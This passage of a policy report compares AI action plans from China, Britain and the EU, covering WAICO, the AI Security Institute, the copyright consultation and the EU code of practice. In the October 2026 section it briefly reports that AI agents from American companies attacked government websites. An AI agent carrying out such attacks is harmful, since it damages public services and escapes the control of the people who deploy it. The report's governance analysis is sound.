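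The Action Plan's twelfth point, on helping developing countries, includes a more unusual safety proposal for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results. This could spare developers from repeating tests in every market and give poorer countries access to expertise they lack. The Action Plan does not specify whose tests would count, and China's influence through the platforms would depend on that.

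The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for cross-border communities, shared technical documentation and safety guidelines for open models and other open-source tools. But it supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources" and does not define "sensitive", so the Chinese government could later withhold a powerful model without contradicting the text.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan relies on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and two other standards bodies, the ISO and the IEC, for technical standards. It also calls for industry to help write standards faster. It describes the UN as the "main channel" for closing the gap between rich and poor countries in digital technology, and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Poorer countries would get joint laboratories, training, shared datasets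 and events that match AI suppliers with customers. The matching events suggest that China expected to sell technology as well as give help.

### Beside the American plan

| | American plan, 23 July 2025 | Chinese plan, 26 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | American dominance in AI | AI as "an international public good" |
| Safety | Voluntary testing of frontier models for named dangers, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | Risk assessment, testing and emergency response, with no agency in charge |
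| Open models | Strong support, with release left to the developer | Strong support, with safety guidelines and an exception for sensitive technology |
| International bodies | Suspicion of the UN, OECD, G7 and G20, and opposition to Chinese influence in them | Support for the UN and existing standards bodies |

Just Security argued that the United States and China were converging despite their rhetoric. Both wanted companies across the economy to use AI, both wanted to spread their own technology abroad, and both treated safety as a real but secondary concern. The US government had given safety roughly equal status with economic opportunity under Biden but had since lowered its priority, while Chinese officials had slowly begun to discuss frontier risks more.

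The two plans converge most clearly on open models, though the Chinese plan was slightly more cautious. According to Just Security, the White House left out the risks of open models altogether. The two governments differed much more over international bodies. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* noted that the Chinese plan did not name the United States or any other country, while the American plan openly treated China as an adversary. It also found no credible mechanism in either plan for bridging the two countries' differences. Mutual recognition of safety tests could have become one, but China did not propose it for that purpose.

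### A reply, or a coincidence?

Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called the timing "no coincidence" in *Reading between the lines*, a collection of comments by the council's specialists, but gave no evidence there. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, accepted that it might have been a coincidence.

The dates alone make it quite likely that the American and Chinese plans came out close together by coincidence. The 180-day deadline for the American plan fell on 22 July, and the annual Shanghai conference met in July again the following year. The three days between the plans also left Chinese officials very little time to write 13 points and get the premier's approval.

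Most of the plan's ideas come from the Global AI Governance Initiative that China proposed in 2023, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. That initiative already contained the plan's appeal to national sovereignty and its description of AI as a global public good.

China was more plausibly replying to American policy in general. Washington had made its aim of dominance public in January, so Chinese officials had six months to prepare a contrasting message. In Just Security's view, Beijing saw a void it could fill in the "America First" era. Without earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the wording changed after 23 July.

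### The plan for use at home

The State Council's opinions on "AI Plus", dated 21 August 2025, are instructions to Chinese officials. The opinions cover science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and cooperation with other countries. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, they set a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, coordinates the work.

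ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* noted that no objective measure exists for these targets. It still predicted that they would affect officials' behavior, because provincial governments study such documents closely to see what Beijing will reward.

The State Council put safety in the last of its document's eight supporting measures. It listed opaque models, hallucinations (facts a model invents) and discrimination as risks, and called for monitoring, warnings and emergency response. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the document, said in an interview quoted by ChinaTalk that the drafters agreed "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". Zhou's remark ranks safety against growth, which the Shanghai plan had not done.

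The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has similar priorities. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus, for China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI, and for better laws and ethical rules on AI.

A foreign official who read only the Shanghai plan might conclude that China was mainly interested in the UN and in helping poorer countries, and would not learn that Beijing had given its own bureaucracy about two years to get most people using AI. ChinaTalk found that the August document hardly dealt with geopolitics and seemed to measure China against itself, so someone who read only that document could easily underestimate China's diplomatic ambitions. Neither document covers military AI, which the 2017 plan did.

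In August, the State Council repeated in an instruction to Chinese ministries that AI was an international public good and that the UN should play the primary role in governing it. Because Beijing used these phrases with its own officials as well as with foreigners, they are somewhat more believable as policy rather than presentation.

The second document, which the State Council issued in August, is also useful for comparisons with the United States. Just Security found the American plan more detailed about frontier risks than the Shanghai text, but part of that difference could come from the Shanghai text being a conference document, since a conference cannot assign work to agencies. The State Council can, so ChinaTalk's comparison of the American plan with the August document avoids this problem. It found cybersecurity almost entirely missing from the August document, so the type of document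 does not explain why the American plan was more detailed on that risk.

### Cooperation, influence or standards

Some readers saw a chance for cooperation in the Shanghai plan. Mark Scott, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's collection, noted that both governments wanted better datasets and wide access to AI. He thought this might let them work together on apolitical standards, and recalled that both had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025), of Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that China's emphasis on putting AI to use could narrow the digital divide, but conceded that the promises of inclusion "lack operational substance". The plan's support for UN bodies that China does not control is the best evidence in the text that its offer of cooperation is sincere.

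Mok described the plan as a "charm offensive" meant to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. The strongest evidence for this view is what China was already doing. Kenton Thibaut, the Atlantic Council's China specialist, described China's years of work to build coalitions of developing countries that would vote with it at the UN. Huawei was also selling governments ready-made "AI in a Box" systems, and Chinese offers of this kind often came with finance and training. In May 2026, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) made an American version of this argument, treating Chinese diplomacy at the UN as a threat to American companies' position.

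Help offered to gain influence can still be useful to the countries that receive it. A ministry that needs a health service chatbot may care more about its price than about Beijing's motives. But the country's citizens may disagree. Iria Puyosa, also of the Atlantic Council, noted that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America often oppose Chinese-influenced data rules because they fear surveillance.

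Others thought China mainly wanted to shape standards. Mok argued that China had tried for decades to move control of the internet from engineers, companies and civil society to governments, and now hoped to do the same for AI through the ITU. The ITU had already published more than 150 AI standards. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council thought China might try to create an AI equivalent of ICANN, which manages internet names and addresses.

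The plan clearly shows China's interest in standards, but it does not support Mok's claim that the private sector would have little or no say. The drafters called for a larger role for industry and named the ISO and the IEC, which are not UN agencies, alongside the ITU. They may not have meant it, but showing that would require evidence from China's behaviour in those bodies.

### An organisation with 38 members

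Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cited Reuters. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Another eight had signed by the end of the month, and ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) put membership at 38 in August. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first member to approve it.

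This is much stronger evidence of commitment than the 13 points were. China has signed and ratified a treaty, and as the host it will probably pay much of the cost of the headquarters for years. Letting the organisation decline would also embarrass China in front of 37 other governments.

SESEC's list of the first 37 members has 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Malaysia and Vietnam are on the list, but India is not. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* noted that no major Western democracy was among the founders.

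WAICO membership offers access to training and technology, and countries have so far given up little to join, so the number of members does not show how many governments share China's ideas about AI. This may change. ChinaTechNews reported that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps. The same number of countries had signed the American AI Opportunity Statement in June. If Washington sends the letter and enforces it, a country will have to give something up to stay in WAICO, and outsiders will be able to infer more about its preferences from its membership. The draft is also the clearest sign so far that China's proposal has affected another government's policy.

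The agreement restricts the organisation to civilian uses of AI. Each member has one vote. The council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, according to Сытник (2026) in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. China therefore cannot pass a decision alone. But Сытник warned that formal equality has limits, because most countries take part in debates about rules while a few control the models, computing power, data and standards. China will probably still supply much of the technology that the other members use.

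WAICO is in some tension with the promise to treat the UN as the main channel. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system. But supporting the UN is one of its three official priorities, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. China also took part in the UN's AI dialogue that July, so it kept its promise to support the UN process while building its own organisation.

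WAICO's other two priorities best fit the view that China is using the organisation to gain influence. One is training, technical cooperation and joint research, and the other is matching suppliers with customers for "AI+" projects, which extends the State Council's domestic programme to other countries. In 2025, Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, SESEC's list of WAICO's priorities did not include such guidelines. China may still shape standards indirectly, since a country that buys Chinese systems and trains its engineers on them may adopt Chinese standards without voting on them. SESEC regards this as an open question.

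### Shanghai, a year later

The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* reported that Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in July 2026. He offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and help for 30 countries with a Chinese weather warning system, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*. That title presents China's offer as a rival to Western AI standards. Ukraine has its own reason for suspicion because Russia is a founding member of WAICO.

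These pledges have numbers that other governments can check, unlike anything in the 2025 plan. They are also small. A thousand training places a year, spread across the developing world, would give many countries fewer than ten each. The conference also produced two more documents, one on cooperation and development and one on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

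In the 2025 plan, China called for AI to be controllable but did not describe what a loss of control would mean. Its position had become more specific by 2026, when Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* reported that China opposed AI that trained itself and became a superintelligence beyond human control. Safety researchers abroad could welcome this, but Chatham House warned that "human control" in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The party may be sincerely concerned about both superintelligence and its own hold over what chatbots tell people, since it would lose that hold if nobody could control the model.

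The rules with the most force came from outside the Shanghai plan. In March 2025, four months before the plan, Chinese regulators issued rules on labelling AI-generated content. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to attach visible labels to much of this content and put hidden ones in the files' metadata. The plan's proposal to make AI services traceable closely resembles these rules. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had also signed voluntary safety commitments, which included a promise to test their models for dangerous weaknesses. The plan cannot have caused either step. Foreign readers could learn more from it about methods China had already adopted than about new duties to come.

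Open models may be a harder test of the plan's promises. Chinese developers told the Asia Society's delegation in 2026 that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models openly, but press reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering limiting exports of the most advanced ones. The exception for sensitive technology would allow such limits. If Beijing imposed them, countries that had built services on Chinese models would face the same problem as the foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, although they could keep using any model they had already downloaded.

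## Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Britain published its plan on 13 January 2025, six months before the American and Chinese plans and from a weaker position. It has a large AI market and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Ministers wanted those companies to build data centres in Britain and to let British officials test their models, so they wrote the plan for foreign companies as well as for voters. Since then Britain has renamed its testing institute, abandoned its preferred policy on copyright and changed its prime minister. It has not passed the law on frontier AI that it promised to consult on.

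### Fifty recommendations and the answers to them

In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired a public research agency, to write the plan. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: terms of reference* (2024), the government told him to use existing research and interviews with experts from industry, universities, regulators and civil society, but did not mention a public consultation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) said only that he would engage "key figures across industry and civil society". Foreign analysts therefore could not compare the plan with consultation responses, although they could later do so in the American case.

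The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford wrote for the UK government, makes 50 recommendations. They include AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning approval and electricity faster, and a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030. That increase is much smaller than the growth in computing needs that Clifford assumed, which was fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold over five years. He expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of Britain's supply, with private and foreign companies providing most of the rest.

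Clifford's last recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in AI companies and offer them data, computing sites and help with recruitment. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI was governed. Clifford thus saw a stake in AI companies as one way for Britain to influence safety.

Only recommendation 23 dealt directly with regulating frontier models. Clifford asked the government to keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which Britain had founded in 2023, the year it hosted the first AI safety summit. He also wanted ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models. He wrote that any such regulation should give top priority to preserving the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built up. Ministers later used a similar argument against legislating at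 all.

In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), published the same day as the plan, the UK government agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations and partly agreed with two. It responded to the remaining one, on copyright, by saying it had launched a consultation. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) nevertheless wrote that the government would implement all 50.

Ministers went further than Clifford on safety. They promised to consult on legislation to protect the public from the "critical risks" of the most powerful models, and said they intended to establish the institute as a statutory body through an act of Parliament. The delivery date for this recommendation was spring 2025. In *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the international law firm Hogan Lovells expected an AI bill limited to advanced foundation models. Another law firm, Bryan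 Cave Leighton Paisner, complained that the government's response had not further clarified the planned regime. A foreign company could reasonably have concluded that a narrow law was coming, but it did not have enough detail to prepare.

### From safety to security

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Britain had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration a few days earlier, and many people therefore connected the two decisions.

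In the UK government's press release for the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The release said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

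*UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, in the trade publication Computing, suggested that Britain was following the United States towards innovation with little regulation. It said the institute would drop "the risks of AI" to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, written for officials in Asia, interpreted the new name as a change of approach. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a shift towards military and security uses of frontier AI.

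Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He said risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He had told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. A minister repeated these points to Parliament and promised to share the research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Computing's account was therefore right about bias and free speech but wrong about the wider risks of AI.

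The funding came later, in the 2025 spending review, when the government gave the AI Security Institute £240 million for testing frontier models, basic safety research and society's resilience to AI. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 frontier models. It had also published a study in *Science* of AI's ability to persuade people, and set up an international project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both projects go beyond a narrow focus on crime and hacking. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it has moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

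A government can easily rename an institute, whether it means to abandon safety research or to protect it from critics. Washington also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, nearly four months after London. Computing described Britain as following America, which reverses the order of the renamings, although the Trump administration's hostility to the older language was already plain. The British institute was far better funded and kept publishing after its American counterpart had stopped, so the name changes alone would have misled anyone comparing the two.

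The new name did convey one real decision, that the institute would not handle bias, which Kyle's letter assigned to other programmes in his department. Foreign regulators who wanted to work with Britain on discrimination by AI systems learned from the renaming that they would need a partner other than the institute.

Other governments still seemed to value the institute. It chairs an international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI, and the American centre was still working with it in 2026. Both would be unlikely if those governments thought Britain had given up the work.

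### A preferred option that 3% preferred

Clifford's recommendation 24 was to make Britain's rules on training AI with copyright material "at least as competitive as the EU". The government had opened a consultation on those rules in late 2024 with four options, and said it preferred the one that would let developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Artists and publishers objected that they would have to find out who was using their work and refuse.

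The consultation closed in February 2025 with 11,520 responses, 10,112 through the online form and the rest by email, according to AlgeriaTech, an online technology publication. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reported that only 3% of respondents, or roughly 300 to 350 people and organisations, supported the preferred option. Like any tally of consultation responses, this is a poor measure of public opinion, but it did show how many were ready to actively oppose the option.

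They fought mainly in Parliament. A data bill went back and forth between the two Houses because of the dispute, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). To get it passed, ministers agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an economic assessment of all four options, by 18 March 2026. Twelve days before the deadline, a House of Lords committee called for a "licensing-first" approach and rejected any broad new exception with an opt-out, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

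On 18 March the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". She acknowledged that most of the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected its previous preferred option, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). Stephens (2026) wrote in *Copyright and AI Training* that the government had been backpedalling for some time.

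Law firms disagreed about which options the government was still considering. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) reported that the government had ruled out a broad copyright exception with no opt-out, whereas Osborne Clarke told clients that all options remained open. Either way, companies still need a licence to copy protected works in Britain for commercial AI training, as they did before the consultation.

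A foreign developer that had planned a British training centre around the preferred option would have made an expensive mistake. Most developers could avoid that mistake by training elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

British objectors did better than the thousands of Americans who wrote to the White House about copyright, because British ministers needed a new law to get what they wanted and the House of Lords could delay it. Governments and companies abroad could have seen this in 2025 by asking who could block the policy. The ministers' preference showed what they would do if nobody stopped them, but it committed them only weakly, since the developers who would regret a retreat had much less support in Parliament than the musicians and publishers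 who wanted one.

### One year on

In January 2026, UK ministers reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that they had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. Because this figure is the government's own assessment, it cannot be compared with the Wilson Center's outside audit of the American plan, but it can be compared with what the government had promised a year earlier.

| Promise of January 2025 | Position in the report of January 2026 |
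|---|---|
| Twentyfold growth in public AI computing by 2030 | £2 billion committed; new supercomputer running in Bristol; sixfold expansion due in Cambridge |
| A first AI Growth Zone, with more to follow | Five zones designated, with £28.2 billion of investment claimed |
| A unit to support British frontier AI companies | Established, with up to £500 million |
| Funding for the safety institute | £240 million |
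| Consultation on a law for the most powerful models | Not mentioned |
| Statutory status for the institute | Not mentioned |
| A competitive copyright regime | No reform mentioned; a pilot marketplace for licensing cultural material |

Ministers delivered the commitments they could meet by spending money or designating a site, but stopped discussing those that needed an act of Parliament. Some of the delivered work was unfinished, since they listed moving the growth zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. The £28.2 billion is mostly what private companies have said they will spend.

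Foreign readers could learn more from the omissions in the official account of the plan's progress than from its score of 38. Kendall's department had promised a consultation on frontier AI by spring 2025. Nine months after that date, the account's section on regulation, safety and assurance described test schemes for new products and grants to regulators but did not mention the consultation. A company could infer that it did not need to prepare for a British licensing regime, although no minister had yet said so.

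### The speech of October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and the public mood had changed. AI agents from American companies had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a "new global code" for AI.

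In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority". He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, saying that earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that expert institutions matter more than statutes. However, AISI has no laws to enforce, unlike the 1833 inspectors.

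The measures came in a statement to Parliament on the same day. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised to create a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and to use frontier AI to strengthen the government's cyber defences. He also said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, could protect essential services from AI. He wrote that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks, and that AISI would help shape international technical standards.

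Foreign readers interpreted Britain's pledges differently. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Britain was preparing to tighten its control of AI and introduce reporting on the safety of models. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presented it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both accounts can be true,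 because the government may want a broad power for a modest purpose. Until ministers write the detailed rules, foreign companies cannot know how much of the power ministers will use.

### The bill that did not come

Narayan had already argued against a separate AI law at the Labour Party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres to build one and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. A lawyer whom Breese quotes called this an overstatement. Training on licensed material is lawful, and a developer that copies without permission risks a civil lawsuit. It was also a strange defence from a government that had spent more than a year trying to loosen the same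 copyright law. The supposed ban also did nothing about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. For example, the government has no statutory right of access to models, no duty on developers to report incidents and no power to halt a release. AISI depends on companies' cooperation, so it may not see a model before release, and it cannot make a company act when they disagree about whether a model is safe.

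On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make AI's risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release because he worried that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. In the same week, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

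The fear has some basis, because the American export control on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 showed that access can disappear. But no British law provoked that restriction. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The government's plan described the country as the world's third largest AI market, which companies would be reluctant to leave. But companies can withdraw early access for testers more easily than they can pull products from a market, and without a law they have no obligation to grant that access.

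The British signal has therefore changed since January 2025. Ministers speak about safety far more urgently, and they have added a cabinet seat, an incident team and a possible power over AI companies through the cyber bill. But they have retreated from their central promise, moving from consulting on a law for the most powerful models to arguing that no single country could pass one. Some of the new urgency is also only verbal. In October, Narayan said AISI had more than 100 specialists, about the same number the government had published in January.

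AISI remains the most reliable part of the British position for foreign governments, since its funding and research have continued through a change of name and of prime minister. Foreign companies can still refuse a British request to test their models. If Reynolds objects to a testing duty only because Britain would be acting alone, his government should want one in the global code that Burnham has promised. The government's position during the G20 presidency will show how far he meant that argument.

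## The European Union's AI Continent Action Plan and consultations on the AI Act

Unlike Britain, which published an AI plan and put off its law on frontier models, the European Union passed a law before writing its plan. The AI Act had been in force for eight months when the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. Foreign governments could compare the plan with the Act. They could also follow the drafting of a code of practice for advanced models, and then a "digital omnibus" law that delayed parts of the Act in July 2026.

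### A plan beside a law

Smuha points out in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that most regulators have relied on ethics guidelines and recommendations for AI, but the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act applies in all 27 member states and covers foreign companies that sell there. It bans a few practices, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and mostly calls for transparency elsewhere. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include dangers to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that break the rules face fines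 based on their worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) covers computing, data, the use of AI in industry, skills and easier compliance with the Act. Computing comes first and is allotted the largest sums. The EU had already chosen sites for 13 "AI Factories", which are public supercomputers with support staff for start-ups and researchers. They are part of €10 billion of investment between 2021 and 2027, and the best have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission also wanted up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, and promised a law to help at least triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

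In the other, more modest chapters, the Commission promised laboratories to pool data from different countries, an AI skills academy, and a strategy to get more companies to use AI, since only 13.5% did so in 2024.

The AI factories were a stronger signal than the gigafactories because the EU had already picked the hosts and was about to buy the machines. The Commission hoped to "mobilise" €20 billion for the gigafactories, much of it from private investors who had not yet committed, and in April 2025 it was still asking who might be interested.

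The plan has no chapter on safety. The Commission wrote that the next frontier models would move towards artificial general intelligence "matching human capabilities", and gave this as a reason to build gigafactories without discussing the dangers. The omission is less of a bad sign in the EU than it would be in most countries, because the EU had already put its safety rules into law.

Foreign readers could learn more from the last chapter than from the spending plans. In it, the Commission promised a help desk for companies and opened a consultation that included questions about the AI Act. The answers would inform "possible simplification of the AI Act". The Commission also wrote that Europe should gain experience with the Act before considering new AI legislation. A careful reader in April 2025 could have concluded that the EU would pass no further AI laws for a while and might soften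 the existing one. Seven months later, the Commission proposed softening the Act.

### Writing the code of practice

The Act requires developers of advanced models to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. European standards bodies were expected to take up to three years to write technical standards, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must prove in other, harder ways that they comply with the law.

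The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, invited participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 joined the opening session that September, including AI developers, publishers, charities and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records 354 written submissions on the first draft.

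The safety rules changed in each of the four versions, counting the final one. Two comparisons show the changes, one by the law firm Freshfields and the other in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

| Version | Main safety provisions |
|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | A list of six systemic risks |
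| Second, 19 December 2024 | Two tiers of risk, with loss of oversight in the first and fundamental rights among "additional risks for consideration"; sample performance indicators |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | 16 safety commitments; still two tiers, with the second described in more optional terms; a fixed minimum standard for protecting models from theft |
| Final, 10 July 2025 | 10 safety commitments; no tiers; each company sets and justifies its own security goal |

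The two tiers caused the sharpest dispute. In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, seven for the European Parliament and one for the member states, wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025) objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said was never what they had agreed. The drafters then dropped the tiers. Under the final code, companies must systematically examine whether other dangers, such as harm to users' mental health, amount to systemic risks. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the change but wanted discrimination added to the code's own list.

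Other late changes favoured developers. The third draft required enough security to protect a model against well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers, a level known as RAND SL3. The final version makes this level only an optional reference point, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Companies also no longer have to publish summaries of their safety reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than ones they have already assessed.

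The drafters kept most of the code's substance when they cut its commitments from 16 to 10. Freshfields found that they had merged commitments rather than removed them, and had extended how long companies must keep records of serious incidents from three years to five. Companies must report such incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Torchio and Goodger regretted the loss of whistleblower protections, though Freshfields reported that signatories still guarantee not to retaliate against staff. The code also kept outside evaluation of new models, with an exemption for similarly safe ones. The more serious weakness is that the AI Office receives a full report only around the time of release, which may be too late to prevent harm from a model that the company has been using internally.

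### Access and signatures

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that technology companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else. According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), the groups found that model developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while charities and small firms could often do little more in meetings than vote for questions with emojis. A Commission spokesman denied favouritism and said everyone had used "the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which model developers had workshops "in addition to" the general meetings. The AI Office took minutes of these workshops, however, and promised to share them with all participants.

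Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported that a few leading American companies saw the latest text when others could not. It argued that some in Brussels had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let companies bargain with their signatures. This is an opinion piece, but Nemitz is a former Commission director. Torchio and Goodger reported that experts from the working groups also described a loss of transparency from about the third draft onwards.

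Twenty-one companies signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models Europeans can download, are not on the list. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it thought of the details.

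The signatures are only moderate evidence that these companies wanted strong safety rules. The Act binds them whether they sign or not, and the AI Office promised signatories a year of leniency. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google also complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

### How foreign governments can intervene

Other governments could officially follow the code because the AI Office invited public bodies from around the world that work on the risks of general-purpose models to observe the plenary. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the American mission to the EU wrote directly to the Commission and several European governments in April 2025 to say that they should not adopt the code in its current form. According to PYMNTS, the mission also asked the EU to pause phasing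 in the AI Act until it had dealt with American objections, and offered help from American technical experts.

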